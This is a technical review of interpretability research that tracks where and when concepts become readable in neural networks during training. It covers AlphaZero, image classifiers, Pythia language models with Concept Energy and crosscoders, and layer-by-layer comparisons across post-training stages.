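Outputs can vary between training runs even when concept scores are stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Four training runs of AlphaZero gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The networks probably had similar knowledge of basic chess concepts but chose different moves.

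### Even layer profiles with concentrated gains

A score that rises early and then levels off produces a fairly even layer profile but a concentrated gain profile. Suppose a concept's score is zero at the input, rises in equal steps to 0.75, and stays there until block 20. The table compares a rise over ten blocks with a rise over five.

| Rise ends at | Evenness of layer profile | Effective number of layers | Evenness of gain profile | Effective number of layers with gains |
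|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 10 | 0.97 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Block 5 | 0.99 | 19.2 | 0.54 | 5 |

The faster rise makes the layer profile more even and the gain profile more concentrated. In the second row, a researcher could correctly report both that the concept's score is spread across nearly all the layers and that only a quarter of them helped make the concept readable.

Residual connections can carry a concept forward, so later blocks don't have to recompute it. McGrath and colleagues infer that these blocks select moves or compute features outside the study's set of concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games, using AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions. It also tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn these concepts.

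Some concepts levelled off, but the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network, so later blocks apparently continued to work out the consequences of possible moves. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable to the probes. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probes' penalty on using many activations may be the cause, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces.

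### Chess concepts that became harder to read

In the well-trained network, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and material imbalance were most readable at an early block and much less readable in later blocks. For material, this drop appeared after about training step 100,000.

McGrath and colleagues think the network probably uses this information for intermediate calculations and not directly for choosing a move or evaluating the position, whether it discards the information or re-encodes it non-linearly. In their model of the evaluation, imbalance had a small effect at step 32,000 and almost none soon afterwards, which supports this explanation. But the explanation fits material less well, because Stockfish's material score remained a strong predictor of AlphaZero's evaluation.

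AlphaZero may also have come to value material differently from Stockfish while still keeping track of the pieces. Stockfish's material score depends on the position as well as the piece counts. When the researchers tested the plain difference in piece counts, they could decode it more easily from deeper layers.

The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also probably reflect a difference between the programs rather than missing knowledge. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore the rest of an exchange because its search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to anticipate what follows.

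The probes may account for some of the drop in accuracy for threats. If the network spreads information about threats over many activations, a probe that can use only a few will miss part of it. Probes for specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, remained accurate, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that the information was still present in some form.

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, fell to a tenth of its previous value at step 100,000, just when material began to fade from the later blocks. Without a run on a different learning-rate schedule, it is unclear whether longer training or smaller steps caused the fading.

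### Short-term and long-term concepts in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found that a concept's position in the network can depend on how soon it matters in the game. The study examined a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and try to connect opposite sides of the board. The main network had eight layers, and the researchers scored nine concepts at about 20 checkpoints. Each concept was a pattern of cells that human players learn to recognise. The simplest is the bridge, in which two empty cells separate a player's pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

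A program generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some without. To measure selectivity, the researchers used a control task that rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. This kept the information but destroyed the patterns' meaning in the game.

Each pattern was tested in two settings. In the short-term setting, other pieces already linked the pattern to the sides of the board, so completing it won the game. In the long-term setting, these links were missing. By the end of training, probes detected the long-term versions best in the middle layers and the short-term versions best in the last layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency.

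Lovering and colleagues suggest that recognising a short-term pattern may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine. Short-term patterns may also be most readable near the output because they determine the next move. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also compares only the layers where each concept is most readable, so a concept that peaks in a middle layer could be almost as readable in all the others.

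The researchers then built boards on which the agent could win only by using the pattern correctly. Its moves began to improve before the probe scores did, although both levelled off near the end of training. This was possible because the agent combines its network with a search, which can find the winning reply by trying out moves. The network then learns to imitate the search. A system can therefore act in line with a concept before its network represents that concept in a form the probe can read.

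Some concepts, such as dead cells, never became fully readable or useful. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, so filling it wastes a move. The finished agent still wasted moves in 25% of the tests, and probes for dead cells scored lower than those for most other concepts. AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, so training does little to discourage such moves. A low probe score may just mean that a concept matters more to people than to the network's task.

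### Textures in ResNet50

In 2025, Schmalwasser and colleagues used FastCAV to track textures in a ResNet50 as they trained it on ImageNet. After every epoch, they scored the last layer of each of the network's four main blocks.

The average score rose during training, though scores for individual textures varied much more from one epoch to the next. The largest jumps came when the learning rate was cut tenfold, and accuracy on test images jumped at the same time. Checkpoints just before and after such a cut may therefore differ more than checkpoints many epochs apart. A study that saves only a few checkpoints should report the learning rate along with the step number, or readers may mistake an effect of the learning-rate schedule for a natural stage of learning.

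Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are more likely to learn textures than later ones. Their results for another, already trained ResNet50 seem to conflict with this, since FastCAV's average accuracy was 98% in the last block, compared with 89% over all the layers tested. Textures may become readable sooner in the earlier blocks even if the last block eventually represents them best, but checking this would require measuring all the layers at each epoch.

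They also ranked the textures within each block by the area under their accuracy curves, which is larger when a texture becomes readable early and stays readable. "Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the second and 32nd in the last. "Lined" ranked near the top in all four blocks. The fall in rank doesn't show that "wave" became harder to read, because if every texture scores between 95% and 99% in the last block, a difference of one or two percentage points could move a texture many places.

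An untrained baseline would show how much of each ranking is due to training. Even random filters can respond differently to different textures, so some textures may be readable before training. Suppose two textures' scores rise steadily to 0.90 during training, "wave" from 0.85 and "lined" from 0.60. "Wave" has the larger area under its curve, but training added only 0.05 to its score, compared with 0.30 for "lined", so ranking them by improvement would reverse their order. A baseline for each block would also separate the effect of the network's structure on the layer profile from the effect of training.

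### Single units that change their concept

In older work, Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection, which labels each unit with its best-matching concept, to checkpoints of an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes. They followed only the last convolutional layer, so the results show when concepts appeared there but not how they spread across layers.

Detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear at about 10,000 steps, which at 256 images per step was a little more than one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in this layer first became texture detectors and then turned into object detectors. However, two units changed from matching roads to matching cars and airplanes. Another matched snowy mountains as early as step 2,446.

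Units also changed when the researchers retrained an AlexNet from classifying objects to classifying scenes. In the layer they measured, 139 of the 256 units kept their concepts. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar, sharing a shape with the old one in 47 cases, a texture in 31 and a colour in 18. One unit switched from dogs to horses, and another from white dogs to waterfalls. The retrained network was almost as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start, and it learned faster. A unit's label at one checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to its later role, even when the network still uses much of what the unit detects.

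### Comparing neurons from different checkpoints

The same neuron may detect entirely different things at two checkpoints, and neurons in separate networks have no natural correspondence. Two methods from 2023 make neurons comparable by placing them all on a shared map, where neurons that detect similar things lie close together.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, present ConceptEvo, which builds its map from images:

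1. Take a well-trained network and find the ten images that activate each neuron most strongly.
2. Give every neuron a position, a list of 30 numbers, so that neurons with top images in common lie close together and randomly paired neurons lie further apart.
3. Give every image a position too, chosen so that the average position of a neuron's top images is close to the neuron's own.
4. For a neuron from any other network or checkpoint, find its top images and average their positions.

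The last step needs no further fitting, so ConceptEvo can add new checkpoints while a network is still training. To test the map, 260 people looked at image patches illustrating groups of six neurons, with one neuron in each group chosen at random, and picked out the neurons that seemed to belong together. Their choices agreed with the map at 0.90 for neurons from one network and 0.86 for neurons from different networks and epochs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

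Concept-Monitor, which Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) developed, builds its map from words. An existing language model turns each word in a list of concepts into a position f(w_i), and another tool measures the similarity s_i between a neuron's activity and each concept. The neuron's position is a weighted average,

u = Σ λ_i f(w_i), with λ_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T).

The constant T controls how much more weight the best matches get. At the paper's main setting of 0.01, a concept with a similarity of 0.20 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.18. This method names each neuron automatically and requires no training, but it can only use words on the list. ConceptEvo is similarly limited because its map depends on what the original network detects.

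In a ResNet-18 that learned to classify scenes, Khan and colleagues found that neurons in the final stage initially clustered around textures and patterns. Many later moved towards objects and scenes, mostly in the first part of training, while earlier stages kept more texture detectors. Zhou and colleagues saw no such shift from textures to objects in AlexNet. The labelling method probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Khan and colleagues report the same trend when they label neurons with Network Dissection. The timing of the checkpoints may matter more, because Khan and colleagues' first one came after about 1,400 steps, long before object detectors began to appear in AlexNet.

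### Concept diversity when training goes wrong

Both methods measure how varied the concepts of a network's neurons are. This kind of spread is separate from a concept's evenness across layers.

Park and colleagues measured diversity by differential entropy, which is high when the neurons are scattered over the map and can be negative when they cluster. They compared a well-trained VGG16 with three networks whose learning rates were deliberately set too high.

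| Network | Learning rate | Epochs measured | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Recommended | 0, 5, 21, 207 | 1.10, 1.90, 2.06, 2.09 |
| VGG16 | 5 times higher | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 |
| ConvNeXt | 5 times higher | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 |
| InceptionV3 | 33 times higher | 4, 70, 71, 100 | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 |

The faulty VGG16 collapsed between epochs 12 and 13. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to image backgrounds, and 40 more epochs of training didn't restore their diversity. In the faulty ConvNeXt, over 30% of the last layer's neurons also came to respond mainly to backgrounds. InceptionV3 also lost much of its accuracy, but recovered within a few epochs as its concepts became more diverse again.

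Park and colleagues suggest that developers could use such signs to decide whether to stop a failing run. Diversity began to fall in VGG16 before the collapse, so it might give some warning. But entropy alone doesn't show which networks will recover. InceptionV3 recovered after its entropy fell to 1.32, while the researchers counted ConvNeXt among the runs worth stopping when its entropy was still 1.52. A developer would also need to know what is normal for that type of network and which concepts the network has lost.

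Overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but poorly on new ones, was harder to detect. Park and colleagues removed a safeguard against it from VGG16 and measured how far the neurons moved on the map while training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%. The average distance was 39% shorter than in the normal network. In an overfitted ConvNeXt, it was less than 5% shorter, which would be hard to notice in practice.

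### Training networks to have more diverse concepts

Khan and colleagues measured diversity with the anchor distance. They chose a set of concept words, called anchors, and averaged the distance on the map from each anchor to its nearest neuron. A low value means that the neurons cover the anchors well. If three anchors lie 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 from their nearest neurons, the anchor distance is 0.4. Adding a neuron 0.1 from the third anchor reduces it to 0.2.

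A ResNet-18 trained with too high a learning rate ended with an anchor distance of 0.47 and an accuracy of 3%, compared with 0.38 and 47.5% for the normal network. Because diversity was linked to accuracy, Khan and colleagues tested whether rewarding diversity would improve a network. They added the anchor distance to the usual loss as an extra term, called a regulariser, so that training also pushed neurons towards concepts that no other neuron covered.

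| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable neurons | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48% ± 0.13 | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, regularised | 48.33% ± 0.08 | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12% ± 0.44 | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, regularised | 49.32% ± 0.02 | 361 | 0.27 |

The regulariser improved ResNet-18 on every measure, raising accuracy by 0.85 percentage points. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 0.20 points, less than the variation between standard runs, and the number of interpretable neurons (those that match some concept closely enough) fell by a third. This can happen because the anchor distance depends only on the neuron nearest to each anchor, so the other neurons can become less interpretable without affecting it. For the same reason, a layer with more neurons tends to have a lower anchor distance, so the anchor distance is a poor way to compare networks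 of different widths.

A network with less variety in some kinds of concept can have other advantages. Khan and colleagues compared a standard classifier with one trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. The resistant network had more neurons for colours than the standard one (30 compared with 2) but fewer for objects such as dogs (1 compared with 15). It was less accurate on ordinary images (83.4% compared with 94.3%), but it classified half of the attacked images correctly, while the standard network failed on almost all of them. Khan and colleagues suggest that the resistant network's more general features may also explain why other researchers found that such networks transfer better to new tasks.

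Diversity can fall during successful training. When Khan and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier to grade eye disease in retinal scans, neurons for objects and scenes became rarer, while those for textures held steady or increased. The average distance between neurons on the map fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.726. The network lost concepts it no longer needed and relied more on the dots and textures that indicate disease.

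## Language models measured through training

Most studies of language models in training measure when a probe can first read a concept. A rising probe score doesn't show whether the training loss still depends on that concept, and probes cover only concepts that researchers chose in advance. Newer methods measure how sensitive the loss is to a concept's directions, or search for features without a predefined set of concepts.

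### Early studies of checkpoints

Wang and colleagues trace this line of research to Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, who in 2019 compared a language model's activations over time with those of a separate network trained to predict the next word's tag. If the two networks' activations grow more alike, the language model is probably learning something close to the tags. Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues (2020) and Leo Liu and colleagues (2021) instead trained probes for particular linguistic concepts at successive checkpoints of ALBERT and RoBERTa respectively, two relatives of BERT, and used the probe scores to judge when each model had acquired each concept.

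In 2023, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that topic, syntax and sentiment drift towards different layers of BERT during training. They also measured the principal angles between a concept's probe directions at different checkpoints. An angle is 0° when two probes share a direction and 90° when they have none in common. Accuracy alone can miss a rotation, because a probe retrained at every checkpoint can stay just as accurate while the directions it relies on change.

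Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tracked how language models' outputs change during training. They found in 2022 that a model's predictions first come to match how common each word is overall, then shift from those frequencies towards the statistics of word pairs and longer sequences.

Wang and colleagues object that the probing studies assume, without independent evidence, that a change in probe score reflects the model's own learning. The language model learns only from the next-token loss and never receives the probe's labels, so they ask when during training that loss is especially sensitive to the directions that carry a concept.

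### How Concept Energy is calculated

The Concept Energy measure starts from a gradient, g. For one token in a text, g lists how fast the next-token loss changes with each of a layer's d activations. If g points largely along a concept's direction, shifting the activations slightly in that direction changes the loss considerably.

The concept's directions come from a linear probe. A probe for a numerical concept has one list of weights, which gives one direction. A probe that classifies inputs into C classes has C lists, but adding the same list to all of them doesn't change its predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the average list and keep the C − 1 perpendicular directions that remain (15 for 16 parts of speech). Together these directions form the concept subspace, written as a matrix U.

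The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, summarises the gradients at N token positions:

G = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ.

Each term g gᵀ is a d-by-d table of the products of the gradient's entries. The sum of the diagonal of G, called its trace, is the average squared length of the gradient. The share of that squared length inside the concept subspace is

π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G).

Even a meaningless subspace captures something. A random one with k directions captures a share of k/d on average, which for parts of speech in Pythia-410M is 15/1,024, or about 1.5%. Wang and colleagues call the comparison with this baseline Optimization Engagement:

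OE = log₂[π / (k/d)].

It is 0 when the concept subspace captures as much as a random one would on average, and rises by 1 each time the share doubles. But a probe can also succeed by memorising words, and the loss may be sensitive to the directions that identify words. To correct for this, the researchers repeat the calculation with a control probe, the same kind that they use for selectivity, and subtract:

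Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control).

Here is an invented layer with four activations. The concept's direction is the first activation and the control's direction is the second.

| Token | Gradient | Squared length | Part along concept | Part along control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | (−2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
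| Total | | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The concept's share is 8/16 = 0.5 and the control's is 4/16 = 0.25. A random direction would capture 0.25 on average, so OE is 1 for the concept and 0 for the control, and Concept Energy is 1. The example also shows why the method averages products of gradients instead of the gradients themselves. Tokens A and B have gradients of opposite sign along the first activation, so the average gradient there is zero, even though the loss for both tokens is very sensitive to that activation.

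If the real and control subspaces have the same number of directions, the random baseline cancels out and Concept Energy is log₂(π_real/π_control). A value of 1 then means the concept's directions capture twice as much of the gradient as the control's. Because π is a share, the overall scale of a layer's activations doesn't affect it. This makes Concept Energy easier to compare between layers than the raw sensitivities behind TCAV.

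### Energy that falls while decodability stays high

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy at every layer of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, which have 24 and 16 layers, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. They estimated the AGOP from up to eight token positions in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Five of their 12 concepts are word statistics, such as a token's overall frequency. Four are syntactic, including part of speech and a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The other three are semantic: the type of a named entity, and broad categories of meaning for nouns and for verbs.

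During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero, and only 59% of the measurements in Pythia-1B were positive. From step 64 onwards, 90% were positive. Pythia-410M was similar, at 55% and 87%. The typical size of the effect varied considerably. In Pythia-410M, the median from step 64 onwards was 1.01 for token frequency, 0.38 for part of speech and 0.08 for parse depth, meaning that the concept's directions captured about 100%, 30% and 6% more of the gradient than the control's.

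For most of the syntactic and semantic concepts, energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then fell, though it stayed above zero. Probe scores usually kept rising or levelled off, so a concept can remain easy to read with a probe long after the loss was most sensitive to it. The network may still be using the concept after its energy falls, because a gradient depends partly on how much error is left to correct, and a concept the network already uses well may leave little error along its directions.

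Other concepts had several peaks. The energy for token frequency often dropped after an early peak and then rose again late in training, long after its probe score had stabilized. Across all concepts, 44.8% of the layer curves in Pythia-410M and 45.8% in Pythia-1B had more than one peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning a concept may require continual reinforcement or happen at several points in training.

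Noise probably causes some of these peaks. The random variation of OE shrinks with the square root of the number of probe directions. Each word statistic has only one direction, so its variation is about 3.9 times larger than that for part of speech. Over half of the curves for word statistics had several peaks, while part of speech had exactly one in every layer of both models. The second rise for token frequency is harder to attribute to noise, because it appears across many layers and the energy is large.

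When the researchers fitted part-of-speech probes on a quarter, a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth of the data, the highest OE rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, even though the language model had not changed. Peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value. Anyone using OE alone could therefore mistake a poorly fitted probe for a highly engaged concept.

### Does energy rise before decodability?

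Wang and colleagues date the change in decodability by finding the two neighbouring checkpoints between which selectivity rises fastest on a logarithmic scale of training steps, and taking their geometric mean. A rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is dated to step √(1,000 × 2,000), or about 1,414. The energy event is the earliest peak larger than a small fluctuation. They average the dates over layers, giving more weight to layers with a higher maximum energy. They treat events less than a factor of √2 apart as simultaneous, because the step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next.

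By these rules, energy came before decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. Part of speech fit this pattern least well. Its two events were simultaneous in Pythia-410M, and energy came slightly after decodability in Pythia-1B. The pattern was much weaker under the paper's two other definitions of the energy event.

| Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier, same, later | Pythia-1B: earlier, same, later |
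|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest point | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

Wang and colleagues prefer the first peak because their hypothesis concerns when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept. But this choice favours the hypothesis, because it compares the earliest of what may be several energy peaks with the largest rise in decodability, which may not be the earliest. Also dating the first clear rise in decodability would make the comparison fairer. The results support the narrower claim that the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before the largest rise in its decodability.

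The researchers also compared both measures with the model's behaviour, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. The probe had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural when nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Its score rose fastest at about step 297 and energy peaked at about step 357, which counts as simultaneous. The model's own choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences improved fastest much later, at about step 1,414, but that test used different sentences from the probe's. A rule based only on the last word before the verb reached 84.7% accuracy on the probe's task, so part of the probe's early rise may not reflect agreement.

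The outputs of Pythia-410M were closest to overall token frequencies at step 256, and those of Pythia-1B at step 128. Both models' outputs then moved away from these frequencies, as Chang and Bergen's work would predict, but probes could still read token frequency from the activations with high accuracy.

### Differences between layers

Concept Energy was higher in the early layers for almost all the concepts, and most of them had a clear single peak there. In the deep layers, the energy for token frequency had almost no peak early in training and instead rose from the middle of training onwards. For the association between a token and the one two places before it, the five earliest layers of Pythia-1B each had a single peak at step 128, but the median over all layers stayed close to zero throughout training. The median can therefore hide a concept whose energy peaks in only a few layers.

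Averaging the dates across layers can also mislead, so a network-wide date is most useful alongside the dates for each layer. In Pythia-1B, the score for token frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, but between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The network-wide date falls between these groups, when hardly any layer's score was rising fastest. Similarly, energy came before decodability for most concepts and layers, but for part of speech in Pythia-1B, energy came later in 13 of the 16 layers.

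By the end of training, the early layers were also the best place to read the word statistics. These are the highest r² values in Pythia-1B, with the layer where each occurred.

| Statistic | Best r² | Layer (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Token's overall log-probability | 0.886 | 5 |
| Log-probability given the previous token | 0.824 | 4 |
| Association with the previous token | 0.625 | 4 |
| Log-probability given the previous two tokens | 0.764 | 4 |
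| Further association with the token two places back | 0.179 | 5 |

The last row covers only what that token adds once the previous token is known. The rows are linked by an exact identity:

log p(token | previous) = log p(token) + association with the previous token.

A probe can therefore score well on the second row partly by reading the token's overall frequency. The same applies to the fourth row, which has an r² of 0.764 even though its newest component is barely readable (0.179). When a concept is a sum of simpler ones, its layer profile may mostly show where the easiest part is readable.

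Selectivity for two syntactic concepts, parse depth and the distance between a word and the word it depends on, was negative at every checkpoint in both models. This is because word identity is very easy to read from the activations, which made the control task easier than the real one. Selectivity still rose during training, so the researchers can date the change, but they advise caution with these two concepts.

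Wang and colleagues stress that Concept Energy describes gradients and is not evidence that a network relies on a concept. It also has the usual weaknesses of linear probes. If the probe can hardly read a concept early in training, the concept's directions are poorly determined, so energy near zero at step 8 could mean either that the loss ignores the concept or that the probe found the wrong directions. The measurements also cover only two models, which come from one family and were trained on the same kind of data.

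### Crosscoders and features nobody named in advance

All these measurements start from a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder can find features without such a list, but when a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, the same feature can have a different index in each one. Matching features across checkpoints is error-prone because, as *Learning to Read Out* points out, even autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds learn partly different features.

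A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted the method, which other researchers had designed for comparing layers. Let a_t(x) be a layer's activations for token x at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b),

where f(x) lists how active each feature is and σ keeps most of its entries at zero. It then reconstructs the activations at each checkpoint as

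â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t.

The feature activities f(x) are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own matrix D_t. Column i of D_t gives the direction of feature i at that checkpoint, and the column's length, called the decoder norm, indicates how strong the feature is there. If a feature has an activity of 4 on some token and decoder norms of 0, 0.1 and 1 at three checkpoints, it contributes vectors of length 0, 0.4 and 4 to the reconstructions. Training the crosscoder penalises reconstruction errors and the product of activity and decoder norm, so the norm shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruction.

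Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each model. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually.

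Once formed, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 has to be present at nearly all of them to pass 60%. The features' directions were less stable. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular, and they continued to rotate, but more slowly, afterwards. A concept vector computed at step 500 would therefore be a poor match for the same concept's direction at step 5,000, even if probes retrained at each checkpoint scored equally well.

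More complex features tended to arise later. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend was weaker across a random sample of 100 features. A language model rated their complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

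Ge and colleagues also traced which features helped Pythia-160M choose the verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb formed later. Different features were the most important at different points in training. An accuracy curve would show steady improvement on the task but not the changes in how the network did it.

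Step 1,000 seems to conflict with the results for Concept Energy, which often peaked earlier, and for the agreement probe, whose score rose fastest around step 300. However, a probe can combine weak signals from many activations, while a crosscoder is trained to find features that are active on few tokens. Ge and colleagues think that the network first learns the frequencies of tokens and token pairs, and that sparse features form mainly after that. A concept may therefore be readable before any single feature represents it. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which limits the precision of the dating.

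### From word pieces to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints and focused on features that matter for grammar. They chose checkpoints where a model's accuracy or its middle-layer activations changed sharply, and trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. For Pythia-1B, the checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third checkpoints.

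For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They call this the indirect effect, IE. Dividing its absolute size at one checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints gives the relative indirect effect:

RelIE_t = |IE_t| / Σ_s |IE_s|.

This has the same form as a layer's share of a concept's total score, but it describes a spread over time. The following features come from Pythia-1B.

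| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model relied mostly on features for particular word pieces or irregular words, and later more on features for whole grammatical categories. New features of this kind kept appearing between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a much longer run of 3 trillion tokens. Like evenness, the shares don't show the total. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining only the features with the largest effects.

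During the training of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced some that had served only one. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their ten most important agreement features at the last checkpoint than at the middle one, though accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, perhaps because their verbs follow more complicated agreement rules. Riemenschneider and Frank found a similar pattern in other BLOOM models, where any two languages came to share about a sixth of the 500 neurons that best predicted a concept. The two studies used different methods but the same model family, so they don't show that all multilingual models develop this way.

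People wrote the feature descriptions, which involves some judgement, and the indirect effects are gradient-based estimates rather than measurements of the effect of removing a feature. The main limitation for layer profiles is that both crosscoder studies examined only middle layers. They show when features form there, but not whether the same features appeared earlier in other layers. Covering every layer would take a lot of compute, because a crosscoder for all 24 layers of Pythia-410M at 32 checkpoints would have to reconstruct 768 sets of activations at once.

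### Changes between layers during post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be a useful assistant. Most release only the first and last versions, but the Tulu 3 project also released the versions in between. The project started from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with 32 layers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained this model on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded answers that a program could check.

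Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared the four versions layer by layer. In each layer, they grouped the activations of up to 100,000 tokens into clusters, which they treat as concepts, and gave each token a degree of membership in every cluster. The similarity of two tokens i and j in one model is

s(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|,

where P_ic is token i's membership in cluster c. The concept-based alignment (CBA) of two models is 1 minus the average absolute difference between their similarities over all pairs of tokens. Suppose that the base model puts "Monday" and "Friday" in one cluster and "the" in another, while the fine-tuned model puts each in its own cluster. The models disagree about one pair out of three, so the alignment is 0.67.

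Alignment between versions stayed above 0.8, and the largest change was between the base model and the SFT version. The DPO and RLVR versions were the most similar, with alignment of about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form before post-training, which modifies them only moderately.

In most comparisons, alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15 (counting from 0), stayed low until about layer 22, then gradually recovered. The drop was much larger in comparisons with the base model. Alignment also fell sharply at the final layer in every comparison, which the researchers attribute to that layer's specialised role in predicting the next token.

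To examine the drop, Specht and colleagues matched individual clusters between the SFT and DPO versions. At layer 14, the best matches made sense, pairing month names with month names, for example. At layer 15, one of the best matches paired the beginnings of names with equality symbols, and more clusters had no match at all. They think that the concepts themselves change at this point, and that layer 14 is especially important for the behaviour that post-training alters.

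The clustering could also cause some of the drop. In the deeper layers of the models studied, only about 40% of tokens belonged to any cluster, and the formula treats two tokens that belong to no cluster as fully alike. Clustering the same model again with different random seeds would show how much alignment falls at layer 15 when the model has not changed.

The absolute values also need careful interpretation because the score isn't corrected for chance. Two unrelated sets of 100 equally large clusters would have an alignment of 0.98, since most pairs of tokens would be in different clusters in both. The differences between layers and stages are therefore more informative than the fact that alignment exceeds 0.8.

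## Whether a concept found in a layer is used there

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a layer, but the network may not use that concept to produce its output. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ for fur and a₂ for stripes, and the rest of the network computes 3a₁. A probe can read stripes perfectly from a₂, but changing a₂ doesn't affect the output. A probe for part of speech may also just detect how common a word is, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

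Determining how much each layer uses a concept therefore requires experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output. TCAV and Concept Energy rely on gradients, which only describe the effect of very small changes. Deleting a concept from a layer is a much larger change and can have a different effect than the gradient predicts.

### Mismatches between probes and outputs

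*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. These networks keep separate activations for each image patch and for an extra token, CLS, that collects information for the answer. In the middle layers, the patches containing objects influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them, perhaps because a patch can contribute to a count without containing the total. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from these patches, but the patches no longer influenced the answer. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing its activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

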